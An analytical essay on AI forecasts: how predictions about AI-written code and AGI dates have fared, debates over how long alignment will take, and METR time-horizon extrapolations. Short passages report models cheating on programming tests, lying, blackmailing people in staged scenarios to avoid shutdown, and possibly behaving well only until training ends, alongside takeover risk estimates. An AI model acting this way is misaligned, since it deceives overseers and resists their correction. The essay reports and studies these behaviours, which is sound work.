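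He did not say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs and talking about programming in general, so most listeners would have understood him to mean code everywhere. Three days later Fortune (2025) reported the prediction as 90% of "all the code produced", and the caption under his photograph turned the twelve-month possibility into a certainty. When Amodei and his colleagues later defended the prediction, they talked mostly about Anthropic. The figures for Anthropic have varied a good deal, partly because they count different things:

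| Date | Share written by AI at Anthropic | Source of the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Amodei | Code written at the company |
| October 2025 | 90%, then "on many teams" | Amodei | Not specified |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research's estimate | Lines merged |
| January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Boris Cherny of Anthropic | Code across the company |
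| May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic | Lines merged into production |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic's stock market filing | Code contributions |

Merged code is code that has been accepted into the shared codebase that other employees use or that the company releases. Programmers also write a lot of code that they never merge, such as a short script run once to draw a graph. AI writes a large share of this code, so including it raises AI's share of the total. Redwood Research guessed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) that the share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted everything that was at all useful. Anthropic explains in a footnote to *When AI builds itself* that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure for May 2026 covers only merged lines. It considers the 80% figure conservative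 because it cannot trace every line that Claude wrote.

On the stricter count, Anthropic reached 90% around the summer of 2026, or perhaps a little earlier. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covers the filing, which deserves more weight than an interview because a company can face legal liability for what it tells investors. Amodei's range ended in September 2025, so his prediction was off by eight months to a year even if he meant only his own company. Redwood Research's October 2025 estimate of 9 to 15 months from the date of the prediction was much closer.

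Redwood Research also estimated the size of the miss. If "three to six months" implies a median of about four and a half, Amodei was giving roughly a 65% chance that it would happen within six months and a 35% chance that it would not. The author thought his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, a real but modest margin that means giving slightly more than twice the probability to what actually happened. Amodei was also right about the direction. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and anyone who expected it to stay there made a far larger error.

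As a prediction about all code, the statement did much worse. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the share of code written by AI in most other businesses at 20 to 40%, up from almost nothing three years earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounted for about 4.5% of public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. That is a minimum for AI's share, since it leaves out other companies' tools and all private code. Anthropic is unusual because its staff had the newest models before anyone else, know how to use them, and have a reason to try them on everything, since they also improve them.

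Even an accurate figure for the share of code AI writes would not show how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand, and AI adds 900 lines of tools for viewing her results that she would not otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of her code, but her original work goes no faster. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between code output and research speed. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By August it judged that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

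Anthropic has since moved to a measure closer to what people want to know. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90%, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on KSL. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work measured, though, including the work it led.

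According to the same Reuters report, 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability. If they are roughly right, most of the speed-up from automated research currently goes towards building more capable AI rather than towards solving alignment.

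### Dates for powerful AI and AGI

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. At the March 2025 event, he said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years. They would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. He was 70 or 80% confident, and added that if progress stopped, people would spend the next ten years laughing at him. His forecast puts these models between March 2027 and March 2029, just after Anthropic's official expectation of early 2027. In the spring of 2025, he also wrote that such systems could exist as soon as 2026.

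He has not moved these dates back. In January 2026 he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. That month he also predicted at Davos that AI might handle most or all of software engineering in six to twelve months, as Fortune (2026) reported, a window that closes in January 2027. His description of powerful AI as able to do "anything you can do on a computer" is unusually easy to test. Researchers could give AI a random sample of remote jobs for several months, then ask the employers whether they would keep it.

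At the March 2025 event, Amodei said Anthropic's models might reach the third of the company's safety levels that year, the level at which a model could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon. Within eleven weeks, in May 2025, Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability. Amodei also recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would help people write code and earn billions of dollars. Both happened, but his recollection is weaker evidence than a dated prediction.

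More of Musk's predicted dates have already passed. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote on X that it would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and that December he still thought the end of 2025 was increasingly likely. In January 2026, at Davos, he said it might happen by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027. He never explained how to measure "smarter than any human", but he presumably didn't think AI had reached that level by the end of 2025, because he set a new date within weeks. In the 22 months after March 2024, his expected date became one to two years later, so it stayed about a year away.

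Hassabis gives longer ranges. In May 2023 he said AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that it was five to ten years off, and in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of it by the end of the decade. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, which is a demanding definition. His forecasts are reasonably consistent, with a central date not far from 2030, but nobody can judge their accuracy before then. He also said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", which is too vague to check.

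| Speaker and date | Statement | Due | A fair test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, October 2025 | An AI research intern | September 2026 | Outsiders compare it with human interns on tasks of several days | Met by OpenAI's own definition and measurements |
| Altman, October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | It completes large projects without human steering | Not yet due |
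| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | June to September 2025 | Share of merged lines | Missed; true at Anthropic about a year late, and not true of all code in January 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | The same | Did not happen, but "may" allowed for that |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models that match Nobel Prize winners and do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | Months of work in a sample of remote jobs | Not yet due |
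| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may handle most or all of software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Whole projects without engineers | Window still open |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | None stated | Missed; he has since named 2026 or 2027 |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | All the cognitive abilities people have | Not yet due |

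### How the statements go wrong

A number can make a milestone look better defined than it is. Amodei's "90% of the code" sounds much more exact than "smarter than any human", but people argued for a year about whether it had come true, because he didn't say what it was a percentage of.

That left room to change the definition afterwards. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly", which narrowed the claim from a group of companies to part of one. Redwood Research thinks a careful listener could have got roughly the right idea, but blames Amodei more than the journalists who reported only the first half. In January 2026,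 Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) described the original prediction as an "operational reality".

Other people, by contrast, made Altman's goals sound firmer than he had. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, presented a goal Altman said he might totally miss as something OpenAI "will have". The Information called it a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI caused some of this confusion itself, because "We think it is plausible" is already a kind of forecast, which one reader could take to mean 20% and another 70%. Readers would not have had to guess if Altman had attached a probability to each goal.

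People also mistake success on a test for success at a job. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The newer model is superhuman at this task, but Anthropic warns against treating this result as a speed-up of real training, and four months later it still did not think its research was going twice as fast.

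In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions where the researcher had gone off course, and asked whether Claude would have chosen a better next step. The judge, another Claude model that could see how each session ended, preferred the AI's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The Next Web described these moments as "difficult junctures", which leaves out that Anthropic chose them because the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude is getting better at catching people's mistakes, but the 64% does not mean that it usually has better judgement than they do.

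### Ambitious targets and inside knowledge

Altman has described the two research goals as the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme. An ambitious date may well help a large company concentrate its effort. The intern goal fits this defence, since OpenAI reports meeting it in the month it had named. The Superalignment programme fits it less well, because OpenAI set an ambitious date but did not give the team the computing power it had promised. A date seems to organise work only while the leadership keeps providing the resources for it. If a date exists mainly to motivate staff, outsiders have little reason to plan around it. Leaders who excuse missed dates as mere targets also can't fairly cite the dates they meet as proof of foresight.

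The other defence is that insiders know more, because they see models months before the public does and know how much computing power is on order. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he would not have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of that size is very good for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times the length of a forecast that covers three to six months.

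Inside knowledge should help most with predictions about one's own company a few months ahead. On its most charitable reading, the 90% claim was such a prediction, yet an outsider's estimate seven months later was more accurate than Amodei's own account of what had already happened. Slow customers can't explain the miss, because nobody adopts Anthropic's tools faster than Anthropic does. The predicted event took about three to four times as long as his implied median of four and a half months. Stretching his forecast of two to four years for powerful AI by the same factor would give 6 to 16 years. A single miss is far too little evidence for such a correction, and AI now does much more of the work than it did in 2025, but the miss is a reason to treat the early end of his range with caution.

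*Fortune* judged in January 2026 that Amodei had been largely accurate about which capabilities would arrive, but less so about their effects. That fits most of the record. He was right that coding agents would soon do most of the typing at Anthropic, but wrong about the timing and about how far this would spread to other companies. A leader who sees a new model do something impressive has good evidence that the capability exists, but much weaker evidence about how reliable it will be on ordinary work or how long people will need to check its output. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code.

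To test how much inside knowledge helps, Redwood Research asks leaders to make predictions for the next 3 to 12 months with clear criteria, such as which software tasks AI will complete on its own or how much it will speed up the company's engineers. Redwood offers to praise leaders who do this, because criticism alone could teach executives to keep quiet. Outsiders would also need enough evidence to check whether the predictions came true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

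## Arguments about how long alignment will take

No one has aligned a superintelligence, so people have to estimate how long it will take from the behaviour of today's models and from how research has gone in other fields. They disagree mostly about how much of the work AI can do and how many mistakes people can survive along the way.

### Leike's case for building a researcher first

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike argues that people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, which might be extremely difficult because it would be so much smarter than they are. People can check the AI researcher because it works at their level and in their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, an AI that equals them could too.

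OpenAI's Superalignment programme rested on the same idea, but by January 2026 Leike had new evidence for it. At the start of 2025, models that companies had trained heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) were behaving badly. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, one Claude model kept cheating on programming tests, and most of these models would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to send his colleagues at Anthropic a memo about it, which he later said "didn't age well". The company's automated audits showed a large improvement between the Claude models of May and November, and some extra training material was enough to reduce behaviour such as blackmail to almost zero, where it stayed.

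There is some evidence that the models behaved well for reasons other than having learned to recognise tests. Anthropic found a set of training data that was making the November model more aware of being tested, and removed it. The finished model noticed tests much less and also misbehaved much less. If it had behaved well only when it recognised a test, one would expect it to misbehave more when it noticed tests less. Anthropic changed other things about the model too, so this was not a controlled experiment.

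The audits are good evidence that developers can correct faults they can see. They are weaker evidence on whether an AI can do alignment research, which Leike calls a "hard fuzzy task" because the answers are hard to score. His team worked on such tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. He suggests workarounds, such as letting models try many ideas, keeping the interesting results and asking the models to replicate them repeatedly.

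A commenter on Leike's post objected that replication may not help if all the researchers are copies of one model. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Suppose each reviewer misses a fifth of the serious flaws in a study. Three reviewers who err independently would all miss fewer than 1% of the flaws, while three copies that miss the same flaws would all miss 20%. The commenter added that nobody can isolate the doubtful judgements and check only those. Even an AI writing a routine program has to decide what to plot and which patterns deserve attention.

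Companies could have models from several developers check one another. This should help somewhat, although those models have learned from much of the same human writing and so can share errors, as human experts do. Leike's argument requires only an AI that people can trust more than themselves, and such an AI could still make mistakes. But nobody has yet shown how to tell when an AI is that trustworthy.

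Evan Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan", but in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he gives reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts. AI will probably take over the research gradually, so people may still have plenty to do when the hardest problems arrive. Developers may also need to solve some of those problems to align the AI that does the research. People who have never worked on the hard parts will struggle to direct that AI or judge its work.

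### Learning from small failures

Another argument that alignment will not take long is that developers can fail and try again. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety because he expects present methods to be enough, gave his reasons in writing quoted by Transformer. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are so expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far improved very smoothly. Each generation should then fail in ways people can survive, and developers can fix the faults before the next. On this view, alignment takes about as long as noticing and fixing faults, and the improvement in 2025 took six months.

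*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity would probably have little trouble aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But if people had three hundred years and no chance to watch an AI become radically smarter, they would very likely settle on a wrong theory. Scholars similarly agreed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, and began to change their minds only after Galileo saw moons going round Jupiter. In alignment, the observation that refutes a popular theory could be a superintelligence killing everyone.

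If that is right, extra years don't help without the right evidence, so asking for a number of years is the wrong question. But having only one attempt at the final step doesn't rule out practice. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, two months after the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Alignment researchers look for similar practice by building "model organisms", models with a deliberate hidden fault, so that they know what a successful fix has to achieve. How long alignment will take depends largely on whether fixes that work on these models also work on a superintelligence.

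Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he told Tom Reed about a model that his team at DeepMind had trained, around 2022, to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team then taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write horrible racist poems, so its good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task. Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but he expects a "phase shift" when models pass human level, and all the existing data come from below that level. He also points out that developers who fail to make a model more capable can try again, whereas a serious failure of alignment may be irreversible.

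### Dalrymple's change of mind

David Dalrymple used to run Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency based on the assumption that people could not trust powerful AI and would have to contain it. Transformer reported that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. By the middle of the year he put it below 5% in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the episode's introduction, his figure had been in the seventies in 2022. His estimate of how long alignment will take is the shortest of all, since his view implies that hardly any essential work is left.

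In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and Dalrymple, who goes by davidad online, discuss Dalrymple's reasons. The 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over one of the world's best players of the board game Go persuaded him that an AI could gain dangerous strategic skill without any wisdom. He thinks language models are different because they absorb human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. He believes the latest ones understand human values, and can reflect on themselves, well enough to be "in the right basin", meaning that they will tend to get better as they improve themselves, much as a ball anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom.

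Dalrymple's evidence comes largely from talking to models. He has tested successive models for wisdom since GPT-2, and in 2025 some began to give answers that impressed him. But a model that had only learned to imitate wise people might give the same answers, and he says he "can't even transfer" his evidence to others. He advises people to talk to the models and judge for themselves, which is honest but gives anyone who hasn't done so little reason to adopt his number.

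Dalrymple's number is also about something other than alignment. He thinks it would be a mistake for humans to keep control of the distant future, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that biological humans are certain to lose their influence gradually. Someone could accept all his predictions and still think alignment is unsolved, because an AI that is wise in his sense may not do what its users intend.

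Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure by very different reasoning. According to Transformer, he has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only if countries coordinate and invest heavily in safety. The debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel published in November was also partly about how much the pleasantness of current AIs shows about later ones. All these people have seen roughly the same models, so more reports of good behaviour from models at the present level may not do much to reduce their disagreement.

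### Whether more researchers would help

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspects that alignment needs many years of sequential work, because quadrupling the number of skilled researchers wouldn't cut the time to about a quarter. He finds that each newcomer with enough vision to lead starts a new line of research. For example, he says John Wentworth's work doesn't really speed up Paul Christiano's or Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Helpers might double the speed of one such leader, but Soares says he has tried several ways of getting leaders to work on the same approach and failed. In his simplest model, every approach would succeed, but only after thirty years of study, so adding leaders wouldn't bring a solution any sooner than thirty years after the first one began.

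He knows this is too simple, since some approaches must be quicker than others. As an illustration, if every approach worked and took between 10 and 50 years, with all lengths equally likely, a single leader would need 30 years on average. If three leaders took separate approaches, the quickest would need 20 years on average, and if nine did, it would need 14. Having nine times as many leaders would therefore cut the wait only roughly in half.

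Soares was writing about people. Copies of an AI might combine their work much better, because they could all follow the same approach. If an AI thinks faster than a person, it could also shorten the time a single approach takes, which extra people can't do. But the similarity that would let copies cooperate easily would also give them the same blind spots.

Optimists also reply that nobody can feel how far away a solution is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and in 1903 the brothers flew. People who don't yet know how to solve a problem may feel equally lost whether the answer is one year away or forty. So the frustration of alignment researchers does not prove that they have decades of work ahead.

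This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that alignment will take decades, but it gives no reason to expect a solution soon. For example, if 90% of researchers would feel lost when a solution is near and 95% when it is far, someone who starts with a 10% chance that it is near should lower that to about 9.5% after hearing that a researcher feels lost, so the feeling carries almost no information. The example of the Wrights also suffers from selection bias, because few people tell stories about inventors who felt far from success and were right.

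The Wright brothers could also easily find out whether an idea worked. After their disappointing 1901 season, they built a wind tunnel, tested many small wings in it, and made hundreds of glides the next year. Unlike people who train today's models, people who want to align a superintelligence can't test their ideas this easily.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale that many people in the field use to describe how hard they think alignment is. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. Olah drew people's views as curves across the scale, because a sensible person can give some probability to every level.

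Early steam engines often exploded. Engineers made them safe with better valves, stronger boilers and regular inspections, and they learned much of this from accidents. Apollo needed some 400,000 people at its peak, but money and organisation could solve its problems. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computer scientists have asked it since 1971 and still had no answer in early December 2026. Money helps less with this question, because answering it may take an idea that nobody has had.

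A harder problem can be solved sooner if far more people work on it. Steam engines took well over a century to become reasonably safe, while Apollo took eight years from President Kennedy's speech to the first landing. Someone who places alignment at Apollo's level of difficulty has therefore not yet given a date, and still has to say who would pay for a programme of that size.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger writes that alignment is no harder than developing the steam engine if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, and he expects them to succeed in that case. But he thinks alignment may well be as hard as the Apollo program, and he has seen little evidence against that. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as resolving P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

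His main reason is that people overseeing a system smarter than themselves cannot reliably tell whether it did the right thing. As long as someone can read a record of what a model did and see the fault, developers can correct it and check again. In November 2025 Hubinger thought that developers had not yet had to oversee a system beyond their understanding. Models were doing so much that people wanted AI to help them read some of the records, but people could still understand what the models had done.

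Hubinger worries that companies will profit from training AIs to run businesses for months or years, and that this training will favour models that gather resources and influence and protect themselves. A model with long-term goals of its own would also have a reason to behave well until training ended. At the start of 2024 he gave this risk a 20 to 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. He still considers it the most worrying possibility, mainly because companies had done too little of this training for anyone to learn much about it. He has become less worried that a model could become misaligned just by learning to predict text, and has lowered his estimate of the chance that this would be catastrophic from 5–10% to 1–5%.

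This limits what Leike's audits can show, because developers would have seen the same improvement in 2025 whether alignment is like the steam engine or like Apollo. Both kinds of problem start with visible faults. Hubinger puts a lot of weight on interpretability because he sees it as one way to keep faults visible. A smarter model can act more convincingly during a test, but it may not be any better at hiding its thoughts from researchers who look inside it.

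AI has made it harder to judge how long problems at the upper end of the scale will take. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. A problem as hard as a famous open problem in mathematics may therefore no longer take decades. But a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether a superintelligence is aligned.

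### How "two to three years" can come out of a sum

A short calculation brings several of these arguments together. Suppose that solving alignment would take *W* years at today's pace. AI cannot speed up a share *s* of that work, such as waiting for a long experiment or for people to decide whether they trust a result. It speeds up everything else by a factor *k*. The time needed is then

T = W(s + (1 − s)/k)

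Take *W* = 20, *k* = 20 and *s* = 0.10. These numbers are invented for illustration. The tenth of the work that AI cannot speed up takes 2 years. The other 18 years of work go twenty times faster and take 0.9 years, for a total of 2.9 years. The table gives *T* for other values, with *k* still at 20:

| Share AI cannot speed up (*s*) | *W* = 5 years | *W* = 20 years | *W* = 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
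| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.30 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 20.1 |

If alignment would take twenty years of work, and AI can speed up all but 5 to 10% of that work twentyfold, then alignment is two to three years away. If the share that AI cannot speed up (*s*) is 30%, it is almost seven years away. Faster AI would then help little, because even infinitely fast AI would leave six years of work. This is why Leike wanted AI to do at least 99% of the tasks. Hubinger expects much human work to remain, which amounts to a larger *s*. Soares's argument is different, because AI might still get through a long chain of ideas faster, even if people must have those ideas one after another.

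The most important number is *W*, the amount of work remaining, and nobody has measured it. Doubling *W* doubles the estimated time. Wentworth's remarks in 2024 imply 30 to 40 years of work at his own pace, while Dalrymple's view implies almost none. If people would settle on a wrong theory even after three hundred years, no value of *W* is large enough. Different choices of *W* can produce almost any date, so a date given without an account of the remaining work deserves little confidence.

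In an informal poll around November 2025, cited in a footnote to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. They therefore valued 75 to 90 people with AI about as much as 100 without it, which implies an overall speed-up of only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. In August 2026, Anthropic's research as a whole was still not going twice as fast. Even a doubling would only cut twenty years to ten. An estimate of two or three years therefore assumes much better AI than companies had in August, and those years would start only once that AI exists and people have reason to trust it. Forecasters have tried to estimate when it will exist from trends in AI progress.

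### What researchers said in the second half of 2026

In an interview with Reed recorded on 29 June 2026, Irving said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he said it could take 10 to 20 and hoped it would. He gave no figure for how long alignment would take. He said the leading companies plan to combine training a model to have a good character, having models help supervise one another, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thought this could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would.

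Irving co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, to look for such arguments using mathematics and small experiments. He thinks AI could automate this kind of theoretical work unusually well because models can already propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. Proof that a popular method must fail would also be useful, because it would give companies a reason to drop the method or slow down. In terms of the sum, he hopes to find work with a low *s*, but he has not yet shown that the results will apply to real models.

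In August, Irving debated Yudkowsky at a conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that the two began by stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is that institutions like today's would fail however long they had, so the two were disagreeing about more than a few years' difference in schedule.

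Paul Christiano gave the most alarming recent estimates, in the interview that Patel published on 16 November. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and had recently joined its board, but he was speaking as a private citizen. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development went at full speed. He also said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. If only a superintelligence could take over, these estimates imply that people would lose control in more than 30% of the cases where one arrives that soon.

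According to Patel's summary, he does expect that fixing the ways models cheat their training and building better graders will help for the next few generations. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that things will probably end badly after that unless the AIs come up with something clever that people have not thought of. With *W* and *k* both at 20, the sum gives a full year even if *s* is zero. A researcher who expects twenty years of work at today's pace would therefore need an even larger speed-up to finish within Christiano's year, and almost none of the work could have to wait for people.

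Christiano would rather have more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, because a company that slowed down for safety could otherwise lose its models to a rival that didn't. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks the security work would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits few people share his view. If superintelligence is a year away at full speed, a pause of that length could give alignment researchers up to twice as long.

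## Forecasts calculated from trends in AI progress

To calculate a date for an AI milestone, a forecaster chooses something measurable, works out how fast it is growing, decides what level would count as the milestone, and extends the trend to that level. The last step is simple arithmetic. People disagree mostly about the earlier steps, especially the choice of level, because nobody has seen the milestone yet.

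### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters start from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the same tasks to people and to models, and rates each task by how long it takes a person. Models usually fail more often on longer tasks, so METR can fit a curve to each model's results and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

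In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes a simple forecast of this kind. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and two more doublings would bring the horizon to 20 hours. Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026 because recent growth looked faster. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

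Suppose that a company could do without human programmers once the 50% horizon reached a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which would end in the summer of 2028 if each takes four months, or in the middle of 2030 if each takes seven. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Starting from one end of that interval instead of the other changes the date by more than a year.

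Both doubling times have some support. METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months, or grow about threefold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR then added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and found much faster recent growth, which the post puts at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of companies' computing power.

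METR's estimate of the doubling time holds up well when people redo the analysis. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes rests on a few attempts or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, an error of that size moves a forecast by only about five months. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

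Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in length is equally hard. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as those that take thirty, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in earlier years was therefore easier to achieve, which is a reason not to rely on the long-run trend alone.

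A larger problem is that a model's horizon varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. He thinks horizons on tasks picked at random inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds a much bigger gap. Using data OpenAI and Google published about their own work, Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from general capability scores are 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google.

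These two estimates disagree partly because Naam compares real work with an extrapolation, while Redwood's author compares it with METR's tests. If Naam is right and the gap stays at a factor of 33, real work is about five doublings behind, a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case the delay would grow too.

METR's own latest results support some of this concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and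 did worse than people. A trend in coding tasks may therefore help a good deal in predicting when AI can replace programmers, but much less in predicting when it can replace researchers, who have to decide what is worth doing.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on a simulation of a leading AI company. The central quantity in its AI Futures Model is effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in software. A new method that reaches the same capability with half the computing power counts as much as doubling the power. Better AI speeds up the research that produces such methods, and those methods in turn produce better AI. The forecasters run the simulation many times, using a range of values for each uncertain quantity, to get a spread of dates. Each forecaster then adjusts that spread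 by hand.

The forecasters can't use the simulation to estimate how much effective compute it takes to build an Automated Coder, the AI that a company would choose over all its human programmers. They first used the time horizon to estimate this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite one would be enough.

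In August 2026 they therefore added two other measures. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale combining many AI tests. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers and on its profit margins. The other is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight because it is clearer how large the uplift would be once AI could do all the coding.

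### A date from three numbers

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates for these in August were that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast.

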